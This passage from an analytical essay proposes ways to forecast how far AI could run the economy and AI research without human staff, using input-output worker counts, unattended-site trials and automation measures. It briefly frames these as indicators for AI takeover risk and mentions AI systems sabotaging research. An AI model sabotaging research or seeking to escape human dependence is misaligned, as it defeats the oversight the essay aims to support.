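| How much would AI research slow down without its human staff? | Benchmarks, staff surveys and company records | AI companies, with outside auditors |

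The best-known forecasting questions don't cover these. Metaculus's two long-running questions on AGI depend mainly on exams, conversation tests, a video game and a model car. Smaller platforms may have something closer, particularly on robot sales. FutureSearch gives about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report, by the end of 2027, that a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating or accelerating AI research. But the outcome depends on what the company decides to report, and it doesn't measure how much the company still needs its researchers.

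**The number of people** needed to keep AIs running matters most for anyone worried about AI takeover. In her debate with Lee, Cotra argued that it makes a big difference whether that number is a million or a thousand (Cotra and Lee). Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

A first estimate is possible now. *AI industrial takeoff* notes that government input-output tables track the full supply chain of every commodity. Let *A* be the table of what each industry buys from the others per dollar of output, *d* the spending needed to run today's AI, and *ℓ* the number of workers per dollar of output in each industry. The number of workers in the whole chain is

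*N* = *ℓ*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*

where *I* is the identity matrix, and the inverse adds up the suppliers, the suppliers' suppliers and so on. In an invented example, data centres produce $100 billion of computing a year with one worker per million dollars, which makes 100,000 workers. They spend half their revenue on equipment. Equipment makers have three workers per million dollars and spend a fifth of their own revenue on each other's parts, so they must produce $62.5 billion and employ 187,500 people. Most of the workers are in the supply chain, where someone counting data centre staff would miss them.

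This method counts employees the AIs wouldn't need, such as those in the advertising department, but leaves out the farmers who feed everyone. An analyst would also have to add replacement machinery, which the tables usually record separately as investment, and suppliers abroad, such as TSMC. The trend in the count may be more reliable than the count itself. A true number of 20 million would take about 43 years to fall to 1,000 if it halved every three years, and about 14 years if it halved every year.

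Forecasters could ask how long a site can run with nobody there, which would show how much it depends on people's repairs and tacit knowledge. An operator could keep everyone out for a day, then a week, then a month, and send people back in if anything became dangerous. The trial has to last longer than the production process. Otherwise, a chip factory might only finish chips that people had started. The rules should also limit the supplies the operator can stockpile beforehand.

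California has collected a similar measure by requiring companies that test driverless cars to report how often a person took over. Those figures were hard to compare because some companies drove on easier roads. Mines would be hard to compare for the same reason, since one in a stable desert would be easier to operate than one that floods.

The number of **robots in paid work** is better evidence than the number shipped, and repair times show whether those robots could replace many people. If a robot runs for a week and then spends two days in the workshop, it is available 78% of the time. If each repair also takes a technician four hours, 10 million such robots would need about 780,000 full-time technicians. If each robot broke down once a year, about 19,000 would be enough. Cotra also asks why robots have poor hands, and whether someone could build a great one for $100 million. If someone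 could, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls with mass production. If nobody knows how, the date is much harder to predict.

**A firm run by AI** would test skills that most benchmarks leave out, such as noticing that a supplier has stopped replying and deciding what to do about it. The rules would have to exclude trivial firms, since a company that owns one vending machine might run for a year with hardly any decisions. They could require a million dollars in sales, many customers and suppliers, and no subsidy. They should let a person sign where the law requires it, as long as that person doesn't change any decisions.

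Luck is a problem here too. If enthusiasts start 1,000 such firms and each has a 1% chance of surviving by luck, about ten will survive, and those ten will make the news. A better question would be what share of firms registered in advance last the year.

**AI research without its staff** is the hardest of the five to test, because no leading company will send everyone home. A company could send a few randomly chosen teams home for two weeks and let AI agents continue their projects. That trial would be too short to show whether the agents would choose good research directions over a year, but it would be more informative than asking employees how much AI helps them.

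### Measuring the automation of AI research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. These seven bear most directly on whether the work still needs people:

| Measure | What it could show | Feasibility, according to Chan and colleagues | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the result | Moderate | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
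| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing the work to checking it | Moderate | Software can't record thinking away from the screen |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether people still choose the direction | Low to moderate | Staff may understate it |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer of them | Moderate to high | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
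| How the company divides its computing power | Whether its own AI agents do more of the work | Moderate to high | More efficient software can offset a rise |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from people to machines | High | Chip prices affect it too |
| What AI may do without approval | How far the company trusts it | Moderate to high | Human approval may be a formality |

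None of these measures is reliable alone. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, so computing is 80% of the total. If chip prices double and the company buys the same number, the share rises to 89% even though AI has taken over no more of the work. Headcount can understate AI's progress, since a company may hire more people for the last tasks AI can't do until it needs none.

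Chan and colleagues raise a related problem with the whole list. If AI did everything except set the direction of research, the measures would show a high level of automation while progress stayed slow. Automating that last task could then speed up research dramatically but barely change the measures. This is a good reason to also run the experiment with absent teams.

Several of the other measures concern oversight, such as how often AI-written work turns out to have defects and how often AI systems try to sabotage research. They help to explain a fall in staff numbers, which employment figures alone can't do. The company may need fewer people if defects stay rare, but it has probably removed people it still needed if defects rise.

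Companies would collect most of these data about themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company about to sell shares might instead overstate it. Outside auditors could check the figures, as METR partly did at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most commercially sensitive figures, such as their use of computing power, to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry totals published.

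### Asking "if"

Two forecasters can give the same probability for opposite reasons, and conditional questions can reveal the difference. Suppose both give a 12.5% chance that a chip factory will run unattended for six months by 2040. Someone could then ask each forecaster how likely AI is to be able to do almost any remote job by 2032, and how likely the factory run would be if AI reaches that point and if it doesn't.

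| | AI can do almost any remote job by 2032 | Unattended factory if so | Unattended factory if not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts AI's mental abilities | 5% | 60% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Doubts robots | 50% | 15% | 10% | 12.5% |

If AI reached that level in 2032, the forecaster who doubts its mental abilities would raise their estimate to 60%, while the one who doubts robots would raise theirs only to 15%. Cotra and Lee could use a question like this to find out how much of their disagreement is about robots.

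Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for another reason. A government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether anything it does would change that chance, so they suggest asking how the forecast would differ under different investments or diplomatic choices. But the answers could overstate the effect of a choice. For example, forecasters might expect repair robots sooner if a government funds them partly because governments tend to fund things that already look close to working.

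### Agreeing in advance when to think again

Sarma and colleagues also want decision-makers to agree on triggers, which are observable events that would make them reassess their plans. Their two examples are AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks and AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. If either happened, decision-makers would need to revise plans that assume a late date.

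The 50% trigger would need much more precise wording, because the share could refer to tasks, hours or spending, and a share of tasks depends on how the tasks are divided. Sarma and colleagues are themselves wary of "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single success changed policy dramatically. They argue that a threshold is hard to choose in advance and that people dispute its meaning once AI crosses it. A sensible compromise is a trigger that requires a review by a fixed deadline but leaves the response open.

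A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place before the number of people AI depends on falls below 10,000. The number halves every two years, the safeguards take four years to set up, and the statistics are a year out of date. The government needs five years' warning, so it should set the trigger at

10,000 × 2^(5/2) ≈ 57,000

If the number began to halve every year, the government would have to set the trigger at 320,000 to get the same five years. It would therefore have to track both the number and how fast it was falling.
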